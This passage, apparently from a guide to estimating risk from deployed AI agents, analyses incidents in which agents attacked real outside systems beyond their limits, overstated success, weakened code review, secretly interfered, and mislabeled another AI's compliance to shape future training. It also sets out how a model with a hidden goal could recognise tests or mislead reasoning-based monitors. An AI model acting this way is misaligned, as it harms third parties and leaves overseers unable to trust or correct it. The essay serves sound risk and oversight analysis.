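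The rate varies by model. Across all seven models, it was 10 runs out of 122, or 8%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol had 1 in 35 runs, or 3%, and the other five models had none in 44 runs. A simple calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35% for Mythos 5, but it assumes that the runs were independent. They weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

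The test conditions also make the rate hard to apply elsewhere. UK AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task appear impossible within the intended limits. The error probably encouraged misconduct, although some agents exceeded the limits even when they had the instructions they needed. The 21% rate is therefore not a sound estimate of the chance that a company's invoice-processing agent will attack a third party.

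The incident rate in Anthropic's own tests depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic found the first three incidents, which involved six runs, by searching about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of one run in about 23,500. It then found a fourth incident, involving one more run, and searched about 481 million transcripts without finding anything else as severe. Seven runs in that larger set is a rate of about one in 69 million. The second rate is lower mainly because the wider search included a huge number of transcripts in which the agent had no opportunity to attack anyone. Neither rate measures how likely an agent is to attack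 when it has the opportunity.

### Which figures can be compared

| Source | Setting | What counted as misconduct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindner and colleagues | 17 simulated scenarios, Gemini models | Sabotage and similar misbehaviour | 2–3% of runs, up to 8% with provocation |
| Lynch and colleagues | One simulated experiment, 20 runs for each of 12 models | Secret interference | 0% for ten models, 5% for Kimi K2.6, 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
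| Lynch and colleagues | One simulated cover-up, 20 runs for each of 13 models | Unauthorised disclosure outside the company | 0–15% of runs, depending on the model |
| Real coding sessions | 8,600 sessions | Severe weakening of review | 1.9% of sessions |
| Real coding sessions | The same sessions | Severe overstatement of success | 1.8% of sessions |
| UK AISI | 122 cybersecurity runs, seven models | Out-of-scope action against real people or organisations | 8% of runs overall |
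| METR | Collected incidents | Deliberate action against the user's intention | 44 incidents, no rate |

None of these figures can safely be used to rank models. Lynch and colleagues gave every model the same scenarios, but they had refined those scenarios on a few models, which may make the others look safer than they are. The two rates from real coding sessions are the most useful for estimating how often something goes wrong at work, but they aren't a fair comparison between models because people used different models for different jobs.

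Rates from different rows can be similar by coincidence. The 2–3% for Gemini comes from scenarios that tempted the agent to commit sabotage, while the 1.9% for coding sessions comes from ordinary work in which the agent often had no check to evade. If the coding agents had been similarly tempted in every session, their rate might have been several times higher.

### What the misconduct says about hidden goals

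Most of this misconduct looks overeager. UK AISI concluded that its agents had acted to complete the task they had been given. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, coordination between agents or attempts to evade oversight. The realistic tests of Gemini support the same interpretation, since we might expect a model with a strong hidden goal to have taken at least some of the chances to weaken its own monitoring. If an ordinary overeager model would have produced nearly all of these cases, the ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1, and the cases are weak evidence for or against hidden goals.

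But some of the models seem to have known they were doing something wrong. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the UK AISI incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. Other developers' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

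Anthropic found the same pattern in an earlier incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library and 15 systems installed it. Researchers reran the model from points midway through the incident, changing the evidence about whether the internet was real. Clearer evidence that it was real led the model to acknowledge possible harm more often but didn't meaningfully change what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. So at least some overeager models will accept a serious risk to other people to finish a task.

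This should raise the estimated loss from an agent with its own goals, even if the probability of a hidden goal stays almost unchanged. The loss depends both on whether the model has such a goal and on whether it would do harm to pursue it. A model that invents identities to pass a security test has shown that it can deceive people to achieve an aim, and that its training doesn't reliably prevent this. If the model did have a hidden goal, the estimator would have less reason to hope that a reluctance to deceive would restrain it.

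The role-playing explanation is also only partly reassuring. One of the Google DeepMind researchers, replying to a reader of *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, argued that a model whose conduct depends too heavily on trigger phrases is effectively misaligned, since people won't avoid every such phrase. This seems right for the rate of harmful acts, because a deleted database costs the same whether the agent was playing a part or meant it. The explanation does matter when asking whether a model has a hidden goal, because a part that it drops when the wording changes is not a lasting aim.

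The strongest evidence that models have goals of their own comes from another experiment by Lynch and colleagues, because the misconduct didn't help the model do its assigned task. They asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. The other AI had refused on ethical grounds in every case, so the correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time when told that the correct one would be used to train future models not to refuse. The error rate fell to 3.3% when it was told that the "compliant" label would be used to discourage the behaviour that label described. The transcripts were the same, so the model was choosing labels partly for their effect on future training.

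This is a small, real example of an agent with its own goals. It is also narrow, and it falls short of a hidden goal because the models often explained in their reasoning what they were doing. The researchers had picked refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, and a stricter definition of "non-compliant" greatly reduced the errors. But Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time when it had an explicit option to decline. This particular goal is a serious concern for a company that uses a model to grade other models, but much less so for one that uses a model to sort invoices.

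An estimator should therefore keep separate figures for the rate of harmful acts and the probability of a hidden goal. The rate can come from counts of harmful acts during ordinary work, adjusted for the model and the company's checks. The probability has to be a judgement, and acts like the false labels should raise it much more than skipped tests do. Both figures need updating when the model changes. In Anthropic's replication of a cybersecurity test with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. However, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is unclear how either would behave against a target it believed to be real.

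## What a clean test record shows about a hidden goal

Suppose a developer tests a model for a hidden goal by putting it in 1,000 situations where it could do harm, and it behaves well in all of them. This is good evidence that the model rarely does harm in situations like those. It may be much weaker evidence that the model has no hidden goal, because a model with such a goal has a reason to behave well whenever it can detect that it is being tested.

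### The rule of three

Statisticians have a shortcut for interpreting a record with no failures. If a model fails a share *p* of its tests and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, so the rule is:

*no failures in n independent tests → failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence*

For 1,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the model's failure rate is 0.3%. A model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

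The rule assumes that an agent behaves the same way in tests and in deployment. This is often reasonable for hijacking. An agent that ignores a planted instruction in a copy of a mailbox will probably ignore the same instruction in the real one, because it isn't trying to pass a test. The main worry is that real attackers will write better instructions than the testers did.

The assumption can fail even if a model conceals nothing, because the tests may leave out the situations in which it would misbehave. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview showed no egregious scheming in 160 audits, which by the rule of three puts its rate of such scheming below about 1.9%. Yet it interfered secretly in more than half of its runs in the experiment by Lynch and colleagues, who had searched for a scenario that would provoke misconduct. The 1.9% limit applies only to situations like those in the audits, and a company may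 not know whether its own agents will face situations like those or ones that provoke misconduct.

Anthropic had the same problem with Mythos 5. Its pre-release audits gave no warning of misconduct as severe as the model's later attacks on real systems. Anthropic says this was because it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. It has since added one but expects that other gaps in its testing remain.

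### Updating on 1,000 clean tests

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate. Estimating the probability of a hidden goal requires Bayes' rule and a starting estimate. Suppose the estimator starts at 1% (an invented figure), and assume for simplicity that a model without a hidden goal would pass every test. How much the clean record lowers the estimate then depends on how likely a model with a hidden goal would be to pass every test too.

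If such a model would misbehave in 1% of tests, independently, its chance of passing all 1,000 is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. The probability of a hidden goal falls to

*(0.01 × 0.00004) ÷ (0.01 × 0.00004 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 4 in 10 million*

If a model with a hidden goal would recognise every test and behave well in it, it is certain to pass, just like a model without a hidden goal. The clean record is then no evidence either way, and the estimator's probability stays at 1%.

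In practice, the estimator won't know whether the model would recognise the tests. If it is equally likely to recognise all of them or none, a model with a hidden goal has a little over a 50% chance of a clean record, so a clean record lowers the probability of a hidden goal only to about 0.5%.

| Clean tests | Model would recognise no tests | Even chance of all or none | Model would recognise all tests |
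|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.37% | 0.69% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.00004% | 0.50% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | effectively 0 | 0.50% | 1% |

If a model with a hidden goal is equally likely to recognise all tests or none, the first few hundred clean tests account for almost all of the fall in the probability that the model has a hidden goal. They nearly rule out a model that has a hidden goal and can't recognise tests. More tests of the same kind can't distinguish a model that has a hidden goal and recognises tests from a harmless one, so going from 1,000 tests to a million lowers the probability by only about 2 in 10 million.

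The problem is that the model either recognises all 1,000 tests or none of them. If it instead had a separate 50% chance of recognising each test, a model with a hidden goal would misbehave in 0.5% of tests, and a clean record would lower the probability of a hidden goal to about 0.007%. The model recognises half the tests on average in both cases, but the remaining probability is about 75 times higher when recognition is all or nothing.

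After many clean tests, the remaining probability of a hidden goal is roughly the starting probability multiplied by the chance that a model with such a goal would recognise every test. To get from 1% to 0.01%, the estimator must be about 99% sure that such a model couldn't recognise every test, and more tests don't provide that confidence. The expected loss from a hidden goal is proportional to the probability that the goal exists. After 1,000 clean tests, an estimator who assumes that the model can't recognise them will therefore calculate an expected loss more than 10,000 times smaller than one who gives the model even odds of recognising them all.

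### Evidence that models recognise tests

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more of these comments than Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's automated audit, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of the model's system card. Anthropic attributed the rise mostly to the newer model refusing more often and wording its refusals differently. The count can therefore change even when the model's ability to recognise a test stays much the same.

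In their experiment with the introspection project, Lynch and colleagues also counted the runs in which a model wrote that the scenario might be a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 12 of 20 runs, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in five. No other developer's model did so in more than two.

Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in seven of the 12 runs where it mentioned a test and in four of the other eight. There are too few runs to show that suspicion made it behave worse, but there is no sign that it behaved better. So although Gemini had apparently noticed that it might be being tested, its conduct here is not an example of a model hiding misconduct from its testers.

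A model may notice that it is being tested without saying so, and what it does say can be unreliable. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that its models seemed to have attacked real systems during cybersecurity incidents because they believed the systems were simulated. After rerunning parts of the incidents and examining the models' internal states, it concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models had said. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. A model with a hidden goal could pass its tests by changing its behavior in the same way when it thinks it is being watched, though this doesn't show that Mythos 5 had such a goal.

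Researchers can also check a model's internal activity for signs that it recognised a test without mentioning it. Anthropic did this and then studied the effect of suppressing that activity, as Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. This is more direct than counting comments, but the evidence can be weak. For Mythos 5's attack, Anthropic says the internal evidence only weakly suggested that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

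UK AISI judges that existing oversight methods largely work on today's systems, partly because models reason in text and have limited ability to game their tests. It warns that these conditions may not last and has identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. In December 2026, the institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### How a developer and a reviewer judged the same risk

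Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an assessment of whether the company's models could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by sabotaging safety research or escaping the company's control. It covers Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic considers misalignment that it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear across a broad range of situations ("pervasive"), and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular contexts. It estimates the risk from each as a product:

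*risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent*

The argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. In the Bayesian example, this means that a model with a hidden goal probably couldn't pass every test. If that is right, clean results are strong evidence against a hidden goal.

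Anthropic also relies on its experience with earlier models, on experiments with training designed to produce misaligned models, and on a review of how it trained the current ones. It concludes that the current models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. It is less confident about misalignment that depends on context, and it lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

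Anthropic rated the overall risk "low". As Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the assessment, the individual claims implied "very low", but Anthropic chose the higher rating because it was uncertain. The company's first assessment of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), had rated a similar risk as very low but not fully negligible.

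In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. In an earlier review, of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had already warned that evaluation awareness might weaken the alignment tests.

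The October review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the assessment, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though METR says that nothing was redacted and that the conclusions didn't change. Even so, the internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

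Anthropic and METR agree that the risk is small but not on why, and this difference will matter when models improve. The following numbers are invented, and neither organization published any like them. Suppose one estimator gives a 0.1% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal and a 10% chance that it could carry out a catastrophe if it does. Another gives 5% and 0.2%. Multiplying the two chances gives a risk of 1 in 10,000 in both cases. If a more capable model has a 50% chance of succeeding, and the chances of a hidden goal stay the same, the first estimate rises to 5 in 10,000 and the second to 250 in 10,000. A "low" rating that depends on limited capabilities therefore needs revisiting with each more capable model, even if the new model's test record is just as clean.

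A company that deploys agents also can't use the "low" rating as its own probability of a hidden goal. The rating covers catastrophes, which require far more skill than most thefts or acts of sabotage inside one business. A model that couldn't escape Anthropic's control might still be able to corrupt a customer's accounts.

Mowshowitz accepts the overall rating but disputes several of the steps, including Anthropic's view that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its tests. Mowshowitz argues that it undermines them much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. This seems right, and it follows from Bayes' rule. The relevant number is the chance that a model *with* a hidden goal would recognise the tests, but researchers mostly measure awareness in models that probably don't have one. A model with a hidden goal has more reason to look for signs of a test and less reason to mention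 them, so the measured rates are probably best treated as a lower limit for such a model.

The distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment may also be less reassuring than it looks. The model's confidence that it is not in training or a test could be enough to trigger the misconduct. Such a model might misbehave across much of its real work while its testers find no problems.

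Anthropic also judges that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment. Mowshowitz disagrees, because misalignment that is still unknown has already got past the developer's checks. In terms of Anthropic's formula, the share of harm that safeguards fail to prevent depends on whether the tests have already failed. If safeguards normally stop 90% of the harm but would stop only 30% from a misaligned model that had passed every test, the unprevented share would rise from 10% to 70%, and using the normal figure would understate the loss by a factor of seven.

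### Could a model hide from every check?

The best reply is that a model with a hidden goal would have to hide it from much more than one set of tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment, and audits in which investigators try to provoke misconduct. Researchers can add interpretability checks, which read a model's internal states. The model might get past any one of these, but it should find getting past them all much harder.

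Passing several checks is stronger evidence against a hidden goal than passing one if the checks fail for different reasons. Suppose a model with a hidden goal has a 50% chance of getting past each of three checks: tests, monitoring in real use and an interpretability check. If these chances are independent, the model has a 12.5% chance of getting past all three, and passing them lowers a starting 1% probability of a hidden goal to about 0.13%. If the same skill would get the model past all three, its chance is still 50%, and the probability of a hidden goal falls only to 0.5%.

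Anthropic makes a similar argument about monitoring. It expects a harmful plan to need many attempts, which would give monitors many chances to notice one. If monitors have a 10% chance of noticing each of 50 independent attempts, they have a 99.5% chance of noticing at least one. Mowshowitz doubts that developers would recognise such an attempt for what it was, because they already see and tolerate a lot of misconduct. They might mistake real sabotage for an overeager agent cutting corners.

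The reply also works less well against a cautious model, which can pass tests it doesn't recognise by behaving well whenever it is unsure. It acts on its goal only when it is confident that the situation is real and nobody will catch it. Such a model has to pass up any real opportunity that looks like a test, so realistic tests can reduce harm even when they reveal nothing. But a clean record in those tests still doesn't show that the goal is absent.

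A clean record in real use avoids some of these problems, since there is no artificial scenario for the model to recognise. But it is only as good as the search behind it. One of Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents happened in January 2026, and the company found it only in August, while it was gathering transcripts to share with METR. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. The evidence had been in Anthropic's own files for months, and the model had not tried to conceal it. (Records of human insiders have a similar gap, because they leave out the people nobody caught.)

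Anthropic then checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness caught two, but would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught this kind of behaviour reliably. A monitor that relies on a model's account of what it is doing can repeat the model's mistakes or be misled by its lies.

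Interpretability checks and audits need a track record too. The investigators in the study by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues caught all three sabotaging models, but an investigator who catches only 37% of such models would have a 5% chance of catching all three. If the true rate were that low, a clean audit would reduce a 1% probability of a hidden goal only to about 0.63%. The rate could be even lower for models that hide their goals.

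### What would make the evidence independent

For this purpose, two checks are independent if a model with a hidden goal is no more likely to pass one after it has passed the other. Another thousand conversations with the same simulator aren't independent of the first thousand, because the details that revealed the first set as tests will probably reveal the second too. Tests that another team builds from records of real work are better, since they are less likely to share those details. They are still only partly independent, because a model that is good at recognising tests in general might recognise both sets.

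Searching old transcripts with a new monitor also helps, because the model could not have adapted its behaviour to a monitor that didn't exist at the time. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts was partly a check of this kind, but it looked for signs of internet access and would have missed a subtle plan that didn't need it.

The most useful experiments target the uncertainty that all the tests share, which is whether the model can recognise them. Suppose an estimator gives even odds that a model with a hidden goal would recognise every test, and researchers then suppress the model's internal sense of being in a test. If this would expose 80% of the models that had been hiding a goal, and the model still behaves well, the probability that it has one falls from 0.5% to about 0.1%. That single experiment would lower the probability far more than 999,000 extra tests. But the 80% is hard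 to verify, because researchers might suppress only the activity that leads a model to *mention* tests and leave its ability to recognise them intact.

Researchers could measure that figure by training some models to have hidden goals and conceal them, mixing these with harmless models, and giving them all to investigators who don't know which are which. The detection rate would come from artificial examples, and a goal that arose by accident might look different inside the model. But the estimator could then use in Bayes' rule a measured rate for models that hide their goals, instead of a guess.

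The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, hopes to avoid relying on samples of behaviour at all. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to track the structure a model acquires during training and use it to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically. In principle, this could work even if nobody had ever seen the model fail, and a model couldn't defeat it just by behaving well in tests. It is still a research plan, and it would need a description of the inputs the model will receive. If that description left out the unusual situations in which the model would fail, the estimate could be wrong for the same reason that Anthropic's pre-release audits were.

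## When the chance of attack depends on the defence

If a company installs a filter that halves the success rate of attacks, the basic estimate of its loss halves too, as long as the number of attempts and the loss per success stay the same. But an opponent who reasons might notice the filter and switch to another route or give up, which could change either figure.

Terrorism analysts have argued about this problem since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used a formula with the same three parts to decide which infrastructure to protect first:

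*risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence*

Threat is the probability of an attack, while vulnerability and consequence correspond to the success rate and the loss per success in the basic estimate. The formula is a simple kind of probabilistic risk assessment, the engineering method that multiplies and adds the probabilities of events along paths to an accident. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) traces it to nineteenth-century flood forecasting on the Thames and finds that it still works well for natural hazards. With floods, for example, the chance of the hazard doesn't depend on the defence, because raising a flood wall doesn't change how much rain falls upstream.

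### The case for the formula

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the formula in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They argued that every probability is conditional on what the analyst knows. An engineer who can't say when a pump will fail gives a probability based on the available evidence, and they argued that an analyst can do the same for a terrorist's decision. They saw "no fundamental difference" between the two cases and called the expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator" of terrorism risk.

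DHS had made a similar case two years earlier. A National Research Council committee had criticised DHS's 2006 bioterrorism assessment, partly because experts had supplied the probability of each choice an attacker might make. The committee thought this probability "should be an output of analysis, not an input". DHS (2008) replied that the experts had discussed the attackers' aims and decisions before giving their numbers, so the numbers already took account of the attackers' intelligence. DHS added that a simpler analysis had confirmed 75% to 80% of its priorities. However, agreement between two of DHS's own methods doesn't show that either predicts attackers well.

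Probability theory allows analysts to put a probability on a person's choice, and insurers do so for burglary. The dispute is about whether analysts can find the right probabilities, and whether those stay right after the defender acts on them.

### How correlated factors reverse a ranking

Cox (2008) objected in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that the formula ignores correlations among its three factors. An example with invented figures shows that accounting for them can reverse the ranking of two risks.

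Suppose a company has two groups of 100 servers, and each break-in costs $10,000. In the first group, any attack on half the servers would succeed, and the other half are secure. Attackers can tell which are which, so each vulnerable server has a 20% chance of being attacked in a year and the secure ones have none. Across the group, the average chance of an attack is 10% and the average chance that an attack would succeed is 50%. Multiplying these averages gives five break-ins a year and a loss of $50,000. But every attack hits a vulnerable server and succeeds, so the true expected figures are ten break-ins and $100,000. In the second group, every server has a 10% chance of being attacked and attacks succeed 70% of the time, so the estimated and true expected losses are both $70,000. Multiplying the averages therefore ranks the second group as the greater risk, although the first group loses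 more.

Vulnerability in the formula means the chance of success *given that an attack happens*. That chance is 100% for the first group, and using it makes the product correct. But a company that tests its servers at random will measure 50%. To get the right number, it has to know how attackers choose their targets.

The National Research Council accepted that analysts could in principle estimate conditional probabilities that capture these links. It still concluded that the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence is "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism, because a choice that affects one factor also feeds back into the others. It kept the three factors as a useful way to break a risk into parts.

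### Estimates that attackers can read

An estimate can also affect the attack it describes. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives two examples, both assuming that the attacker knows the defender's results.

In the first, the defender's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker skips the top two because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two because they may be too hard to carry out, so it chooses the third. Whatever order the experts choose, the attacks they rank as most likely have no chance of happening, so the estimate is self-defeating.

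In the second example, the attacker has little idea which attacks would work and tries the one that the defender's experts think most likely to succeed. This makes the estimate self-fulfilling, because even if the experts had ranked the attacks at random, the attacker would still have tried their top choice.

The experts might produce the same ranking in both examples. Its accuracy depends on what the attacker does with it, so better data about past attacks wouldn't establish whether it is accurate. Keeping the estimate secret would prevent both problems, but Brown and Cox argue that a secret estimate can still lead to a bad decision if the attacker learns something the defender doesn't know.

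### The two-target example

Suppose an attacker can attack one of two ports, A or B. Both sides know that an attack on A has a 30% chance of success and an attack on B has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if the port has no defences. The defender can defend one port heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both ports lightly, which cuts the deaths at either to 200,000. The attacker cares only about whether the attack succeeds.

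An analyst who stops there will predict an attack on B and recommend defending B heavily. If the prediction is right, the heavy defence saves 540,000 lives on average, because the attack has a 60% chance of succeeding and in that case the defence saves 900,000 people. Defending both ports lightly would save 480,000.

Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and the attacker then chooses B. Otherwise the attacker turns to A, which has a 30% chance of success. The expected savings are:

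*heavy defence of B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives*

*light defence of both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 lives*

Splitting the defence now saves 36,000 more lives, only because what the attacker can learn has changed. The defender knows nothing new about either port. Brown and Cox add that the research must be good enough to change which port the attacker chooses. If it could only move B's chance of success to 40% or 80%, and A's to 25% or 35%, the attacker would choose B every time, and the simple analysis's answer, to defend B heavily, would be correct.

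If the attacker can check both ports and prefers A when both would work, the probability of an attack is 30% for A and 42% for B. There is a 28% chance that neither would work, in which case there is no attack. Brown and Cox call this the lowest-risk case because it is the only one in which an attack might not happen. That is misleading if risk means expected loss, because every attack that does happen succeeds. Without any defence, the expected deaths are 720,000, compared with 600,000 when the attacker can check nothing.

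### Choosing the smallest worst case

The defender may not know what the attacker can find out. Brown and Cox's remedy is to list the attack probabilities that are consistent with what the defender does know, work out the expected loss of each defence under each of them, and choose the defence whose worst result is least bad. Their figures give these expected deaths:

| Defence | Attacker can check neither port | Attacker can check B | Attacker can check both | Worst case |
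|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy at A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 | 612,000 |
| Heavy at B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 | 342,000 |
| Light at both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

The rule selects the light defence of both ports. Like insurance, this choice protects against a worse outcome, but it leads to an extra 60,000 expected deaths if the attacker turns out to be unable to check either port.

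Whether the worst-case rule is worth following depends on how likely the attacker is to have the information. Suppose the attacker can check either B or nothing. If the chance that they can check B is below 62.5%, defending B heavily leads to fewer expected deaths. The worst-case rule does not use this probability, which makes sense if the defender has no idea what it is, but is wasteful if the defender has good evidence that it is low.

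The rule also depends on which acts the company lists. If it includes every possible act by an agent with access to everything, the worst case may be the loss of the whole business under any defence, and the rule then can't help it choose. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025), which applies these ideas to communications networks, therefore uses two measures. The first is the loss under the worst attack, which shows how bad things could get. The second, which is closer to a forecast, is the loss when attacker and defender each do what is best for them, taking into account drawbacks for the attacker such as effort and the risk of detection.

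### When the attacker can see the defence

In the two-port example, the defence doesn't influence the attacker's choice, because the attacker wants only to succeed and the defences only reduce the number of deaths. Suppose instead that the attacker wants to kill as many people as possible, can see the defences, and can't check either port. If the defender protects B heavily, attacking B would kill 60,000 people on average and attacking A would kill 300,000. The attacker therefore switches to A, and expected deaths are five times what the defender planned for. With a light defence at both ports, the attacker's best choice is still B, and expected deaths are 120,000.

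This calculation is a small version of the alternative that Cox recommends. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence for which that response does the least damage. The calculation produces the probability of attack, so the defender doesn't have to supply it at the start.

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) derives general rules for dividing a limited defence budget among sites. A defender guarding against chance events should concentrate spending on the sites where it does the most good, while one facing a strategic attacker should spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of giving each site a share in proportion to its risk.

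In an invented example, a company could lose $100,000 on one system, $80,000 on a second and $60,000 on a third, and it can afford controls that reduce those possible losses by $60,000 in total. An accident would have a 50% chance of hitting the first system, a 30% chance of hitting the second and a 20% chance of hitting the third. An opponent would attack the system with the largest remaining possible loss.

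| How the company divides the $60,000 reduction | Average loss from an accident | Loss from an opponent who picks the system |
|---|---|---|
| All to the first system | $56,000 | $80,000 |
| $40,000 to the first, $20,000 to the second | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| In proportion to possible loss | $64,500 | $75,000 |

Concentrating the controls saves $4,000 per accident compared with spreading them to equalise the losses, but it costs $20,000 more each time an opponent chooses the target. Spreading them is better on average if more than about one harmful event in six comes from such an opponent. Proportional allocation is worse than spreading, both for accidents and when an opponent chooses the target.

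### The replies

Ezell and Collins argued in a letter answering Brown and Cox that the "toy examples" didn't show that the proposed methods would scale to real terrorism problems, and that intelligence analysts obviously do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim, and that analysts can't take account of what terrorists know when the terrorists know more than the analysts do.

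They supported the second point with an invented record of about 2,100 attacks. Type A attacks had succeeded 46% of the time and type B attacks 11%, so a defender would probably strengthen the defences against type A. But skilled attackers had carried out most of the type A attacks, and unskilled attackers had carried out nearly all the type B attacks. Within each group, type B worked about twice as often: 91% against 50% for skilled attackers, and 10% against 5% for unskilled ones. If the new defences pushed attackers from A to B, each group's success rate would roughly double.

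Brown and Cox are right that a counterexample disproves the general claim, but one counterexample doesn't show how often the formula fails in practice. Their two-port example is also weaker evidence against probabilistic methods than it looks, because the analyst's mistake is to treat the attack on B as certain. An analyst who considered that the attacker might do research could reach the better answer with ordinary probabilities.

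*Probabilistic Modeling of Terrorist Threats* (Paté-Cornell and Guikema, 2002) had already proposed a way to avoid such false certainty. Its method makes the probability of each attack proportional to the defender's estimate of that attack's expected value to the attacker, and updates the estimate as both sides learn. If the attacker in the two-port example cares only about success, the method gives A a one-third chance of attack and B a two-thirds chance. The expected deaths are then 140,000 with a heavy defence of B and 100,000 with a light defence of both. So a probabilistic method can also recommend splitting the defence, even though it does not explicitly model research.

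DHS had a good objection to its critics' models, which assumed that attackers would choose the most damaging option. Even the US government couldn't always predict which biological attack would do the most damage. DHS said that such a model should use the consequences the attacker *expects*, and that nobody had the data to estimate those. Assuming that attackers choose the best option may therefore be as unrealistic as assuming that they choose at random.

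The National Research Council noted that a defence will look more effective than it is if an analyst ignores attackers' ability to switch targets, and less effective than it is if the analyst ignores deterrence. The council recommended exploring game theory and other alternatives to fixed probabilities, but acknowledged that full game-theoretic methods weren't ready for problems of realistic complexity.

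Specialists still use both approaches. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) lists probabilistic risk assessment as applicable to intelligent, adaptive opponents, but says the scenarios and their probabilities are hard to identify. It describes game theory as the standard approach to such opponents, but says it depends on knowing what they know, want and have. It also lists adversarial risk analysis, which predicts an opponent's choice by modelling the opponent's aims and beliefs as uncertain.

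### An outsider who adapts from a distance

Someone who plants instructions for a company's agents usually has to adapt by trial and error, which limits how fast the factors change and gives the company a chance to notice.

Suppose that 80% of hostile texts arrive by email and the company installs a filter that stops them all. If the attackers carry on as before, the expected loss falls by 80%. If half of the blocked attempts move to web pages and succeed as often as existing attempts there, the expected loss falls by only 40%. The company can check which case is closer to the truth by counting the hostile texts on each route before and after installing the filter.

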